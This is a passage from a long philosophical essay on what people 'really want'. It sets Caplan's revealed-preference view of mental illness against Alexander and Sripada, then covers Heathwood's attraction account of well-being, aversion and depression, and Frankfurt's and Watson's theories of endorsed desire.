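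Caplan could say that a migraine is a constraint because the sufferer can't stop the pain, whatever anyone threatens. But Alexander points out that an anxious person can't stop the anxiety at gunpoint either. Both conditions involve constraints if we count feelings, and neither does if we count only behaviour. This is a strong argument, and in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* (2023) Alexander complained that Caplan had never addressed the migraine example.

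The closest thing to an answer is a footnote in *The Depression Preference*, a post on Caplan's blog Bet On It. Caplan acknowledges that bodily symptoms can respond to incentives too, since family pressure may get a diabetic to lose weight. But he says that takes time, whereas a drinker can respond immediately to "I'm divorcing you unless you stop drinking right now". This distinguishes drinking from diabetes, but not from scratching, which a person can also stop at once.

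Alexander instead separates two things that Caplan calls preferences. *Goals* are preferences that a person would want to have, and *urges* are preferences he would rather be without. Goals are close to what we have called endorsed preferences, but Alexander's urges include only the unwelcome ones. He imagines a machine that remotely gives Caplan an urge to slap himself in the face. Caplan doesn't enjoy the slapping or think it reasonable. He could resist the urge in theory but never manages to, and he loses his job and his friends. Everyone would agree that he should find and destroy the machine. Saying that he is simply doing what he prefers would miss what has gone wrong.

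Alexander pictures the brain as giving each option a strength and carrying out the strongest. He takes this from research on lampreys and doesn't claim that it is exactly right for humans. Going to her child's wedding has a strength of 100 for one woman, and staying in her room with a migraine has a strength of 200, so she misses the wedding and is miserable about it. Had someone threatened to shoot her, her fear of death, at 9,999, would have got her to the chapel. A longer example follows a man whose drinking changes with his circumstances:

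| Circumstances | Staying sober | Drinking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inherited risk of alcoholism | 100 | 0 | Sober |
| High inherited risk and crippling anxiety | 100 | 200 | Drinks |
| Takes naltrexone, a drug for alcoholism, and joins Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 | Drinks |
| Adds therapy, a warning from his boss, a $20,000 pledge and a book on self-control | 190 | 180 | Sober |
| A friend dies and he stops going to meetings | 170 | 200 | Drinks |

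The man wants to look after his family in every row. What he does depends on which number is larger, so his drinking in the second row doesn't show that he has stopped caring. The gun adds a huge number to one side. His response to it shows what he would do if there were a gun, but it is poor evidence that he could have stopped in his actual circumstances just by trying harder.

Caplan accepts that people often feel torn, but denies that this makes them ill. His example is Judas, who betrayed Jesus, felt terrible guilt and hanged himself, yet nobody concludes from this that he was sick. Caplan also suggests that many gay teenagers would take a pill to become straight, and asks whether that shows they are sick. Alexander concedes that this case is awkward for his distinction, because a gay man in a strict religious community may have strong urges that he doesn't endorse.

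The pill is a good objection to defining disease as an unwelcome urge, but the two men disagree less than they appear to about what a person wants. In *The Depression Preference*, Caplan describes a button that would remove a drinker's craving, and bets that many alcoholics would press it. He calls this second-order desire a *meta-preference*, but holds that they still prefer to drink and that "you still are the preferences you really have". No test with a gun could establish that last claim, because both sides agree on what the drinker would do at gunpoint and with the button. They disagree about which of these choices shows who he is. In *Rational Fools*, Sen proposed replacing the single ranking of preferences with a richer structure that includes rankings of rankings, which would leave room for both the preference and the meta-preference.

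The drinker's actions don't prove Caplan right either. Alexander's 2015 post describes an alcoholic who attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, binges after one terrible day, and is so ashamed that he tries to kill himself. If we should trust choices because they involve sacrifice, then hundreds of meetings should count for at least as much as one binge. Alexander adds that about 95% of psychiatric outpatients go voluntarily. He argues that if all this were an attempt to avoid blame, people would have to be telling a huge number of lies to cover up very little.

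Some alcoholics say that they are drinking themselves to death and nobody can stop them. Alexander agrees that this is rational in a sense, because they have so many problems that drinking is more pleasant than facing them. He thinks many would accept help if they expected it to replace the alcohol with something that worked equally well. A choice among bad options shows which one a person prefers, but the drinker may dislike them all.

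### When self-control runs out

Alexander, like Caplan, still assumes that people always act on their strongest motive. The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, thinks the trouble starts with this assumption. He calls it the Law of Desire: whenever people act intentionally, they do what they are most strongly motivated to do at the time. It implies what he calls the Law of Revealed Desire, that an intentional act shows a person's strongest motive. Suppose a woman washes her hands for the thirteenth time in a row, although her skin is cracked and painful. If the second law is true, we already know that she wanted to wash more than she wanted to stop, and no other fact about her could show otherwise.

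Sripada rejects both laws because he thinks human motivation has two parts. Thoughts, habits, cravings and shifts of attention, which he calls *pulses*, arise spontaneously and lead to action unless something stops them. People also have goals, which are fairly stable and tied to their considered judgements, and they can use their goals to suppress or redirect pulses. He calls this *regulatory control*.

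Psychologists use simple experiments to study how people suppress impulses. In the Stroop task, people see a word such as "red" printed in blue ink and have to name the colour of the ink, so they must hold back the tendency to read the word. In another task, they press a button for every letter except X. Because perhaps 90% of the letters are not X, pressing becomes a habit that they must suppress when an X appears. Brain-imaging studies have found that when smokers or dieters try to reduce a craving, activity rises in brain regions involved in control and falls in regions involved in reward.

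People sometimes fail to regulate their impulses, so they don't always act on their goals, even when it matters. A person can sincerely have the goal of listening to a lecture, feel an impulse to attend to a ticking clock, and end up listening to the clock. Her behaviour is then a poor guide to what she most wanted.

Sripada argues that in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), control fails because of *cumulative burden*. A person might have an unwelcome thought that her hands are contaminated, and an urge to wash them, dozens or hundreds of times a day. She can resist any single urge without much difficulty. But resisting takes effort, which is unpleasant, so she feels bad for much of the day. Resisting also uses the mental capacities she needs for planning and solving problems, so she has to give up other things she values. The burden builds up over months until her control predictably fails.

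The gun-to-the-head test is misleading because it tests a single urge on a single occasion, when even someone with severe OCD can hold out. The hard part is resisting the hundreds of urges before and after, which the test leaves out. Caplan contrasts mental illness with paralysis, where a single observation is enough to show that incentives make no difference. Sripada replies that the limits in mental illness are just as real but show up only over long stretches of time.

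Caplan could answer that unpleasant effort and lost opportunities affect choices just as a price in money does. A person who gives in to an urge to wash because resisting takes too much effort or makes her miss too much is behaving as economists expect, and her washing shows that she prefers it to further resistance. Sripada would say that she is, in a real sense, coerced from within. Both descriptions fit the facts, as they do when someone hands her wallet to a robber. She prefers losing the wallet to being shot, but it would be strange to conclude that she wanted to give him her money.

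His account of ADHD is harder to recast in terms of incentives, because in it self-regulation fails by chance. Suppose a student meets 200 distractions in a day and resists each with a probability of 99%. She will still give in to two of them on average, and has about an 87% chance of giving in at least once. These lapses are slips, and need not reflect decisions that the distractions were worth it. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how someone could give in every day for years without wanting to, even though a threat would get her to resist any one distraction.

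Sripada also asks why people who supposedly prefer to be disorganised attend a clinic month after month for demanding treatment. If they are only responding to pressure from others, he argues, we should redescribe their options as "chasing variety and having trouble with people" and "not chasing variety and having no trouble". On Caplan's view, people who prefer the second option will simply do it, and if they prefer the first, it is a mystery why they are in the clinic.

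He thinks the appeal to meta-preferences fails for a similar reason. Take a depressed man who stays in bed and also seeks treatment. If staying in bed is his strongest preference, we can't explain why he works so hard to get rid of it. If his meta-preference is stronger, something must be preventing him from doing what he most prefers. Caplan might reply that the preference for staying in bed is stronger in the morning and the meta-preference is stronger in the afternoon, when he goes to the clinic. That is consistent, but it gives up the idea that the man's actions reveal one thing he really wants.

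Sripada acknowledges that his account doesn't settle whether what a person "most wants" is her strongest goal or her strongest pulse, or whether the two can be compared at all. If she most wants whatever pushes her hardest to act, the Law of Desire might still hold. Sripada gives reasons for thinking that a person's actions can diverge from her goals, but we need an argument that her goals are the better candidate for what she really wants.

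### Hidden wishes

The caller's friend can accept all this and still say that she secretly wants to be belittled. On this version of the view, actions reveal wishes that a person doesn't know she has. Slow News Day's *Having* (2023), a personal newsletter post, describes hearing the idea from a therapist as "Having is evidence of wanting," which the therapist connected with Carolyn Elliott's *Existential Kink*. The writer felt like staying in bed all day but also felt that he shouldn't waste the day, and he came to think that he wanted both the bed and the chance to tell himself off for being in it. The idea frightened him, but he found it useful because it made him responsible for the whole pattern.

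There is a reasonable case for looking for hidden wishes. Some people repeatedly end up in the same painful situation, and a benefit they haven't noticed might explain this when chance and ignorance would not. On Econlib (2006), Caplan discusses one such theory, Edward Hagen's suggestion that depression works somewhat like a labour strike. Depression often follows a serious setback and involves a loss of interest in nearly everything. In our evolutionary past, a family could not easily replace a member who stopped contributing, so withdrawing might get people better treatment. Caplan also quotes Szasz, who has a similar explanation of a man who insists that the FBI is watching him. In Szasz's view, the man wants to be a star but nobody cares about him, and the FBI would only follow someone important.

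Some of these theories can be tested because they claim that a hidden wish for a definite benefit causes the behaviour. If depression is a strike, it should tend to ease when other people make concessions, and it should be less common in people nobody depends on.

"Having is evidence of wanting" is much broader, and it holds only when people who want something are more likely to end up with it than people who don't. Suppose a friend thinks there is a 30% chance that a colleague likes being overworked, and then sees him volunteer for every committee. If 80% of people who like overwork would do that, and only 20% of other people would, the chance rises to about 63%. If the colleague catches the flu instead, the chance that he wanted to be ill stays the same, because people who would like to be ill catch it about as often as people who wouldn't. Similarly, the caller's ringing isn't evidence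 that she wants contempt, because the pull she admits to would make her ring just as often if she didn't want it.

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper raises a more general objection, aimed at the claim that everyone always acts to maximise their own utility. She argues that the claim is empty if a person's utility is just whatever that person acts for. Some utility theorists try to give it content by bringing in unconscious desires. They say that people are conflicted and self-deceived, and sometimes act on destructive desires that make them unhappy, so it isn't trivially true that people always get what serves their conscious ends.

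Piper replies that this does not save the theory. If an unconscious desire defeats the caller's conscious aims, it must achieve some unconscious aim. Her conscious plans become means to that aim, and the hidden satisfaction outweighs her bad Mondays by definition. There are also no firm rules about when a theorist may bring in an unconscious desire or what the desire must be. Piper concludes that for any self-defeating act, "an unconscious desire it satisfies can always be found." Nothing the caller does could count against the theory, because if she rings, a theorist can say she secretly wants contempt, and if she stops, that she secretly wants to punish him or wants the pleasure of missing him.

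Defining utility by behaviour has the same problem. Piper argues that if any action counts as maximising a person's utility because she performed it, we can interpret her as a maximiser whether or not her behaviour is consistent. Alexander makes a similar complaint about Caplan's gun-to-the-head test. Police sometimes order a psychotic man to stop attacking them or be shot, and he carries on. Alexander argues that if Caplan says the man preferred to attack and die, no result of the test could count against Caplan's view.

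Piper objects only to the claim that the theory covers all human action, and says that her objection has no bearing on the theory's validity within market economics. Her objection also leaves room for particular unconscious desires, such as the wish for a second child that Katherine may have had before she was aware of it. The caller's friend could look for the kind of evidence that Katherine found, but she would have to say in advance what she expects to see if the wish is there and what would suggest that it isn't.

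## The view that real wanting is being attracted to something

The caller's behaviour shows that she is disposed to ring. People who equate real wanting with attraction think it matters more whether the calls appeal to her in any way. The fullest case for their view comes from a debate about what makes a life go well.

According to desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and badly to the extent that she doesn't. Stronger desires count for more. If she wants her team to win and it does, she is better off even if she feels no satisfaction and never hears the score. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, finds an early version in Plato's *Gorgias*, where Callicles holds that to truly live, a man should let his desires grow as large as possible and satisfy them all. Many economists and philosophers now accept some form of the theory.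 One reason is Peter Railton's idea that nothing can be good in itself for a person if she would find nothing attractive in it even when rational and aware.

The theory needs an account of which desires count. In his 2019 paper, Heathwood answers that only attractions do, but he otherwise excludes very little. He counts desires that rest on mistakes, desires about other people, and desires that a person would rather not have.

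### Two meanings of "want"

Heathwood starts from an example by the philosopher Justin Gosling. A man has worked indoors all morning and longs for fresh air. As he gets up to go out, a note arrives from an acquaintance who relies on his company and is now deeply depressed. The man goes to see him with a sinking heart. Later he says that he really wanted to go for a walk and didn't want to make the visit at all.

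Someone might object that he was free to go for the walk but chose the visit, so he must have wanted the visit more. Both remarks sound true, but they contradict each other if "want" has only one meaning, so Heathwood concludes that it has two.

Derek Parfit gives a shorter argument. Two friends are deciding how to spend a day together, and one says, "I don't want us to do what I want us to do," because he wants them to do what she wants. He isn't contradicting himself, so Parfit argues that "want" must change its meaning partway through the sentence. A critic could reply that "want" keeps the same meaning, and that he wants one outing considered by itself and another once he takes her wishes into account. But this reply doesn't work for Gosling's visitor, who says that he had no desire to make the visit, rather than a weaker one.

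Wayne Davis, G. F. Schueler, Melinda Vadas and L. W. Sumner had all drawn roughly this distinction before, under various names.

In the behavioural sense of wanting, a person wants to do whatever she does voluntarily, so she cannot voluntarily do something she has no desire to do. In the attraction sense, people often voluntarily do things they have no desire to do, and they can also refuse what they most want.

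The two senses also differ in how we measure strength. We measure a behavioural desire by what a person would choose and an attraction by how much the thing appeals to her. Choices may give us only a ranking. The visitor's desire to see his friend is stronger than his desire for a walk if we go by what he would choose, but it has no strength if we go by how much the visit appeals to him.

Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, doubts that these are two kinds of desire. A person may start a project with enthusiasm, lose that enthusiasm but carry on, and later regain it. It would be surprising if her desire had changed in kind each time, since she wanted the same thing throughout. Heathwood allows that there may be a single state with two magnitudes, its influence on the will and its felt force, and says that his solutions would work equally well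 in that case.

Philosophers also disagree about which of the two, if either, is really desire. Galen Strawson thinks that a link to feeling is part of what desire is, but that a link to behaviour isn't. Michael Smith prefers an account based on dispositions. Heathwood calls attractions "true desires", but he says that his theory of well-being would still hold even if they turned out not to be desires.

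### Four problem cases

Heathwood supports his proposal with cases in which people get what they most want in the behavioural sense and don't seem to benefit.

In one example, two friends both long for the last slice of pizza. One pretends to be full and lets the other have it. He craves the slice all evening but never wishes he had chosen differently. He seems to have made a sacrifice, yet he did what he most preferred, so a theory based on behavioural desire implies that he did what was best for himself. Some theorists avoid this result by not counting desires about other people. Heathwood thinks this excludes too much, since a fan benefits when her team wins even though her desire is about the team. On Heathwood's own account, the generous friend did make a sacrifice, because the slice was what appealed to him and he didn't get it.

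The result can change if the generous friend enjoys being kind. Suppose the slice appeals to him with a strength of 4, and the thought of his friend eating it with a strength of 3. He would do slightly better to eat it himself. If eating it would also make him feel guilty, with a strength of 5, eating it is worth 4 − 5 = −1 to him, and giving it away is worth 3. Heathwood accepts that kindness is in a person's own interest in cases like this.

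Mariqueo-Russell objects that some people are enthusiastic about real sacrifices, such as a parent who gives up her life to save her children from terrible harm. Her sacrifice attracts her, so the distinction between attraction and behavioural desire can't explain why it is bad for her. Heathwood could instead say that it is bad for her because, by dying, she loses everything that would have attracted her later.

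Parfit imagines a case of compulsion in which he makes a man addicted to a drug. Every morning the man wakes with an extremely strong desire for an injection, and he always has plenty of the drug. The desire, the injection and the after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, but the desire would become extremely painful if he left it unsatisfied for an hour. He satisfies 365 more desires a year than he used to, but it is hard to believe that his life is any better. Warren Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. If these men act without enthusiasm, they have only behavioural desires, and satisfying those does them no good on Heathwood's theory.

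A smoker resolves to quit, and for a month he craves cigarettes almost constantly but resists because he knows they cause cancer. At every moment he gets what he most wants in the behavioural sense, which is not to smoke. That should make it a good month, but he would say it was terrible. Quitting might benefit him later by preventing cancer, but if he dies of an unrelated aneurysm when the month ends, the effort will have gained him nothing. Heathwood's explanation for the bad month is that smoking appealed to him strongly throughout and not smoking had no real appeal.

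The last case comes from Fred Feldman. Lois is taking some children round a museum when she overhears a visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one of the dinosaurs. She agrees, and forms a desire not to be eaten by one. If we measure strength by choice, this is one of the strongest desires she forms all day, since she would give up more to satisfy it than almost any other. The theory implies that overhearing the remark did her a great deal of good. But she is no better off than if she had never had the thought. She was never afraid, so she feels no relief. Heathwood says that her desire is merely behavioural, and would involve real feeling only if she thought she might be in danger.

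A single change to the theory deals with all four cases, which is a good reason to think that attraction matters more to well-being than behavioural desire does. But the cases are about benefit, so we need a further argument to draw conclusions about what a person really wants. It seems natural to say that the visitor really wanted the walk and that the generous friend really wanted the slice. It is less natural to say that the smoker really wanted to smoke, since he could have told anyone who asked that month that he really wanted to quit.

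### Cravings and aversions

Attraction in Heathwood's sense includes cravings, such as the desire for a cigarette, as well as the desire to get a job offer or see a candidate win an election. If Parfit's addict looks forward to his injection and likes its effects, Heathwood accepts that the addiction benefits him, even if he wishes he didn't have it. Heathwood argues that this seems wrong only because we are thinking of ordinary addiction, which brings illness, worry and neglected responsibilities. Without those, giving someone the drug is like introducing him to a food or a hobby that he comes to love.

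That is a reasonable answer for a drug the man enjoys. But a strong craving need not involve much attraction. Parfit's addict knows he will be in great pain if he waits more than an hour, so he may take the drug only to avoid the pain. He would then be acting from aversion, which is being against something, as when people dread it or hate the thought of it.

Several philosophers now argue that aversion is a separate attitude, and more than an attraction to the opposite. In *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, Daniel Pallies compares his desire not to be covered in ants with a desire to be on television. He loathes the idea of the ants, but he takes it for granted that he won't be covered in them and isn't excited about it. Television is the other way round, because he has happy daydreams about an interview and doesn't mind that it will probably never happen. He illustrates the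 difference with rough numbers, where 0 is the position of someone who doesn't care either way:

| Desire | He gets what he wants | He doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Not to be covered in ants | +1 | −5 |
| To be on television | +5 | −1 |

If a single strength fixed both the benefit and the harm of each desire, and the two desires were equally strong, their rows would have to match. But if we raised the +1 to +5, he could greatly improve his life by learning to dread many things that never happen. If we changed the −1 to −5, a happy daydream would do him serious harm whenever it didn't come true. Pallies concludes that satisfying an attraction is good for us and getting what we are averse to is bad for us, in proportion to the strength of the attraction or aversion.

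Others deny that attraction and aversion are different attitudes. Sumner argues that a person who wants it not to rain this afternoon can equally well describe herself as averse to rain or as wanting dry weather, since a dry afternoon gives her what she wants either way. Pallies replies that a person who dreads clouds plainly has a different attitude from one who delights in sunshine, even though the same sky would suit both.

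Heathwood has since moved in this direction. In his 2019 paper, he holds that the smoker's month is bad because of his unsatisfied cravings. In *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* (2022), he tentatively concludes that the basic harm is getting something one is averse to, rather than failing to get something one wants. Kelley reaches the same conclusion in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?* He starts from a principle that mirrors Railton's, that nothing can be bad in itself for a person unless she has a negative attitude towards it. His example is Jason, who has always wanted to be an architect but lacks the ability. On this principle, never becoming one is bad in itself for Jason only if he has a negative attitude towards that fact, and having wanted to be one isn't enough.

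*Attraction, Aversion, and Meaning in Life*, by Ayars, describes a professor who teaches to avoid being fired, marks essays so that her students won't be angry, and does research because she is afraid of being insignificant. She avoids everything she fears, so her desires are all satisfied. Another professor does the same work because its prospects appeal to her. Ayars thinks the first professor's life would feel empty, and that she would wonder what the point of it was. If real wanting is attraction, she gets nothing she really wants, even though she succeeds at everything she attempts. That seems a fair description of her life, and a record of her choices would not reveal it.

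Fanciullo, in *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare*, accepts that desire and aversion are different attitudes but argues that many desire-satisfaction theories can't explain why the feelings they cause matter. Suppose Nora orders a pizza and it never arrives. Her disappointment is bad for her. On a theory that combines desire satisfaction with Kelley's account of harm, it can be bad in itself only because she is averse to feeling it. But getting something you know you are averse to causes anxiety or dread, so her disappointment should also make her anxious. That anxiety would be bad for her only because of a further aversion, which would cause more anxiety, and so on without end. People who miss out on a pizza don't normally feel this anxiety. The argument may show that some feelings are good or bad for us whether or not we have a desire about them. It does much less to undermine the claim that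 wanting something means being attracted to it.

### Flat feelings and calm commitments

Depression can remove a person's enthusiasm for nearly everything. Tully (2017), in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, distinguishes losing the motivation to do things from losing pleasure in them, and argues that a severely depressed person who loses both may have no desires left. He cites Viktor Frankl's account of prisoners in Nazi concentration camps who lay on their bunks, wouldn't get up for roll call or meals, and no longer responded to threats. If they wanted nothing, desire-satisfaction theory implies that release would not have been good for them, which is absurd. Andrew Spaid, in his thesis *Desire Satisfaction Theories and the Problem of Depression*, adds that some depressed people have very few desires, nearly all satisfied, so the theory appears to imply that they are fairly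 well off.

Yu (2025), in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, replies that the objection is weaker because it works only where a depressed person has no feelings of any kind. This reply may save theories that count every desire, but Heathwood's theory is more vulnerable to the objection because it excludes desires for things people pursue without enthusiasm. Mariqueo-Russell points out that people with a mild loss of pleasure often pursue things this way, and that it would be strange if nothing they still pursued mattered to their well-being.

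The same problem arises for what people really want. Suppose a depressed father gets up every morning to make his daughter's breakfast and feels nothing. We wouldn't conclude that he doesn't really want her to be fed. A defender of the attraction view could answer that attraction is partly a disposition, so he may have it without feeling it today. The newest version, *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies, 2025), argues that the attitudes that make things good for us are dispositions to take pleasure in them. Taking pleasure in something means having a pleasant experience that represents it, not merely one that it causes. The father might be disposed to take pleasure in his daughter's breakfast but unable to while he is ill. Tully has doubts about hidden desires of this kind. If a severely depressed man gets his favourite meal and feels no satisfaction, it seems wrong to say that he has benefited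 because he secretly still wants it. Tully also notes that not all of a person's desires return when the depression lifts.

The experiences of other depressed people strongly support the attraction view. Mariqueo-Russell cites a man who wanted so much to be at his son's wedding that he prepared for it by having electric shock treatment, which he had always hated the idea of. On the day, he couldn't get out of bed, and he said that it broke his heart. His grief is much better evidence of what he wanted than his behaviour that day, which on its own might lead someone to conclude that he preferred to stay at home.

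Calm people raise a different difficulty, since someone may care about a thing for decades with very little excitement. Heathwood discusses an extreme case, a being who plays chess superbly and tries to win, but is neither attracted to winning nor bothered by losing. He argues that winning does it no good. He suspects that anyone who disagrees is picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who cries and finds things appealing, rather than a chess computer.

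Most lifelong commitments are not like this. A woman who has quietly looked after a wood for forty years would be very upset if a developer cut it down, and she may look forward to each spring. Attraction can also persist through long periods without much pleasure. Ayars describes a student pianist who could have more fun on holiday than in repetitive practice, but is still drawn to the thought of playing well.

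A harder case for this view is a man who promised his dying brother that he would run the family shop. He has kept his word for thirty years, though he doesn't like the shop and doesn't expect to. Every morning he thinks it over and is content with his choice. If keeping the promise doesn't appeal to him, the view implies that he hasn't really wanted to keep it in all those years. That is believable if it means that he has given up a lot, but much less so if it means that someone who sold the shop on his behalf would be giving him what he really wants.

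### Whether an observer can detect attraction

Economists favour the behavioural sense partly because they can observe choices. Heathwood concedes that attraction is harder to measure, since a person may choose something that doesn't appeal to her, but he rightly says that being easy to measure doesn't make a theory of well-being true. Still, a friend who wants to know whether a person is attracted to something needs evidence.

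We can rarely tell from a single act whether a person is attracted to what they pursue. Ayars imagines two guests at a party who each cross the room to talk to a stranger, one because he is drawn to her and the other because he is afraid of seeming antisocial. Both do the same thing, and both would rather talk to her than stand alone.

Their feelings are more likely to differ when their expectations change. According to Fanciullo, a person attracted to something typically feels delight when she thinks she will get it and disappointment when she thinks she won't. A person averse to something typically feels dread when she thinks it will happen and relief when she thinks it won't. If the stranger leaves before either guest reaches her, the guest who was drawn to her should be disappointed, while the one who was only afraid of seeming antisocial may be relieved.

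These feelings depend on what a person believes, so the best time to look for them is when she gets news. In an example from Pallies's 2025 paper, three violinists play at a party and are too absorbed to notice whether anyone is listening. One is a grateful beginner who would love an attentive audience but doesn't expect one. Another is arrogant and hates the idea of being ignored. The third only wants her fee. Only the beginner would be thrilled to learn afterwards that the guests had been enthralled, and only the arrogant one would be upset to learn that nobody had listened. An observer would need to see both reactions to tell all three apart. Their choices wouldn't separate the beginner from the arrogant violinist, since both would have chosen an attentive audience over an inattentive one.

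An observer who sees both reactions could still be wrong. Most desires mix attraction with aversion, people hide disappointment out of politeness, and depression can flatten all these feelings. It can also be unclear what exactly appeals to someone. Heathwood notes that a heroin addict may come to like preparing and injecting the drug as well as the high, because people tend to become attracted to things they associate with what already attracts them. If such a person took a dose that had no effect, he would get only part of what he wanted. An observer who saw him look forward to the injection could not tell from that alone whether the injection, the high or both appealed to him.

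On this view, the caller really wants to be belittled only if the idea of his contempt appeals to her. Her friend would therefore learn more from seeing whether she is pleased or disappointed when he is kind than from counting how often she calls.

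## The view that a person's real wants are the ones they endorse

People who think a person's real wants are the ones they endorse would say that the man who promised to run his brother's shop really wants to keep it, though it doesn't appeal to him, because he stands by that choice when he thinks about it. For the same reason, they think the caller really wants to leave the phone alone, even on nights when she calls.

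The best-known source for this view is Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), reprinted in Watson's collection *Free Will* (1982). The essay is mainly about what makes a being a person and what makes a person's will free. Others have since used his ideas to decide which of someone's conflicting desires is really theirs.

### Frankfurt's addicts

Frankfurt uses "want" so broadly that a man can want to do something even if the idea stirs no feeling in him, or if he believes he doesn't want to do it. He uses "will" more narrowly, for the desire that moves a man to act, or would move him if he acted.

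Frankfurt noticed that a person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. In one of his examples, a doctor who treats drug addicts thinks he would help them better if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to want the drug but has no wish to take it, and he might sensibly make sure that he can't get any. Another man already wants to concentrate on his work, and he wants that desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt calls a wish for a particular desire to determine one's actions a *second-order volition*. Only the second man has one, so "wanting to want" something can be poor evidence that a person would like to have it.

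Frankfurt then compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. Frankfurt argues that by forming a second-order volition that his desire to refrain should win, the addict makes that desire "more truly his own" and withdraws from his desire for the drug. He can therefore sensibly say that he takes the drug against his will, although his own desire moves him.

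The wanton addict may be clever about finding the drug, but he never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons, and says that wantons are not persons. This is a bit stipulative, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, since we would surely still call an adult without such volitions a person.

The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If the craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it. He can't help taking the drug, but Frankfurt thinks he still takes it of his own free will, since he is moved by the desire he wants to be moved by.

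An observer who only saw the three men inject themselves couldn't tell them apart. If real wants are endorsed wants, though, the unwilling addict really wants to stop and the willing addict really wants the drug. The wanton has no real want beyond whichever desire is stronger at the time. The willing addict shows that someone can endorse a craving. Frankfurt doesn't require good reasons for endorsing a desire. He says second-order volitions need not be moral and that a person may form them capriciously.

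### Watson's objection

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a second-order desire should have special authority. The unwilling addict already has two conflicting desires, and adding a second-order desire, Watson writes, "is just to increase the number of contenders." The addict might not care whether his second-order desires prevail, in which case he is a wanton about those desires too. A third-order desire would only raise the same question.

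Frankfurt anticipated this objection. He answered that a person can identify so decisively with a desire that no question about higher orders remains. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to work doesn't have to ask whether he wants to want that. Watson thinks this answer is arbitrary if the man just refuses to consider higher orders, because he has given no reason for stopping there. If the man's commitment settles the matter, Watson thinks Frankfurt is admitting that something else matters, and the orders of desire explain very little about what the man really wants.

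Watson also thinks that people usually commit themselves to courses of action rather than to desires. Over breakfast the caller probably thinks about what to do, not about which of her desires to favour, and concludes that she should leave the man alone. She then naturally wants her wish to leave him alone to be the one she acts on. On Watson's account, this second-order volition comes from the judgement, so it can't be what gives the judgement its authority.

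He therefore replaces the orders of desire with two sources of motivation, an idea he takes from Plato. People are moved by what they judge to be good, which he calls *valuing*. They are also moved by appetites and emotions that arise regardless of those judgments. For example, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any merit in the act. More often, a person sees some value in a thing but wants it far more than she values it.

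Valuing is hard to define precisely. Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and aims that she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. These, together with her beliefs about the facts, lead to judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her values must also have some influence on what she does, so if she were never inclined to act on a supposed value, we would have reason to doubt that it was hers. The caller's behaviour is therefore still evidence of what she values, and handing over her phone on Sunday is good evidence that she means what she says.

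Watson answers the question he put to Frankfurt by arguing that a person can reject any one of her values only by relying on others she still holds. If she rejected them all at once, she would have no point of view from which to judge anything. She can, however, be indifferent to a second-order desire without losing that point of view.

His view also readily allows for appetite. People value eating partly because they get hungry, and most would think it a loss if someone abolished hunger and fed them on tasteless capsules. Watson reports that H. G. Wells saw sex and the attainment of a world society as the main themes of his life.

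He also warns that some desires change what a person seems to judge, but only while they last. This fits the telephone case, where the caller may sincerely say at ten at night that one more call is reasonable. She disagreed before the desire began, and once it has gone she will disagree again and be sorry that it swayed her. Her opinion at breakfast therefore has a better claim to be her own than her opinion at ten.

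Watson later conceded that people can do something wholeheartedly without judging it best. A student out dancing the night before an early shift may think she ought to go home, stay until three, and feel that the choice was fully her own. She doesn't endorse staying in Watson's sense, but it would be odd to treat her wish to dance as foreign to her.

### Decisions and wholeheartedness

Frankfurt revised his view too. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) he wrote that a person makes a desire her own by deciding in its favour. He compared this decision to checking a sum, to show that it need not be arbitrary. Someone who has added up a column of figures twice could always check again. She may stop because she is bored, but if she is confident of the answer, she has a reason to stop.

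Frankfurt came to put most weight on *wholeheartedness*. A person is wholehearted if she is fully on one side of a conflict, and ambivalent if she is on both. The unwilling addict can be wholehearted while he still craves the drug, if he is wholly against the craving. The caller might endorse both her wish for a quiet life and standing by a man she once promised to stand by. If so, the endorsement view doesn't yet tell us what she really wants. On Frankfurt's later view, as MIT OpenCourseWare's notes summarise it, she can't remove this ambivalence by an act of will.

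The same notes discuss the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's question of why identification matters. Negligence is a problem for the answer that people are responsible only for the desires they identify with, because we blame a negligent driver who doesn't identify with failing to look. Scanlon prefers the answer that identifying with one's desires is part of psychological health. That is believable, and it makes wholeheartedness a good condition to be in. But a person might become wholehearted by persuading herself out of something she cared about, and her wholeheartedness would then be a poor test of what she had wanted.

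### Urges and goals

Anna Salamon's *Urges vs. Goals* defends a simpler version of the view, without orders of desire. She describes Joe, who studies for long hours and is proud of how driven he is, but spends much of that time doodling and looking out of the window. Someone sends him a link about which degrees lead to the highest earnings, and he never gets round to reading it. We might conclude that he doesn't really care about making something of himself.

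Salamon thinks it is usually a mistake to conclude that people don't care about a goal because they fail to act on it. People are often bad at turning goals into urges to take the necessary steps, even when nobody doubts that they care. They are as bad at researching hospitals for themselves as for their parents. If failing to research a parent's hospital showed that a man didn't care about his parents, failing to research his own would show that he didn't care about staying alive. Yet he would run from a tiger, and he might fight one to protect his parents. This is a good reply to people who treat every lapse as proof that someone doesn't care.

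Salamon also argues that nobody could live by urges alone. A driver has an urge for her car to work, but getting an oil change is never what she would most like to be doing. Salamon says she has known people who noticed how strange their goals were and tried to live by pure desire, and that it went badly for them. This shows that people need goals, but not that their goals are what they really want.

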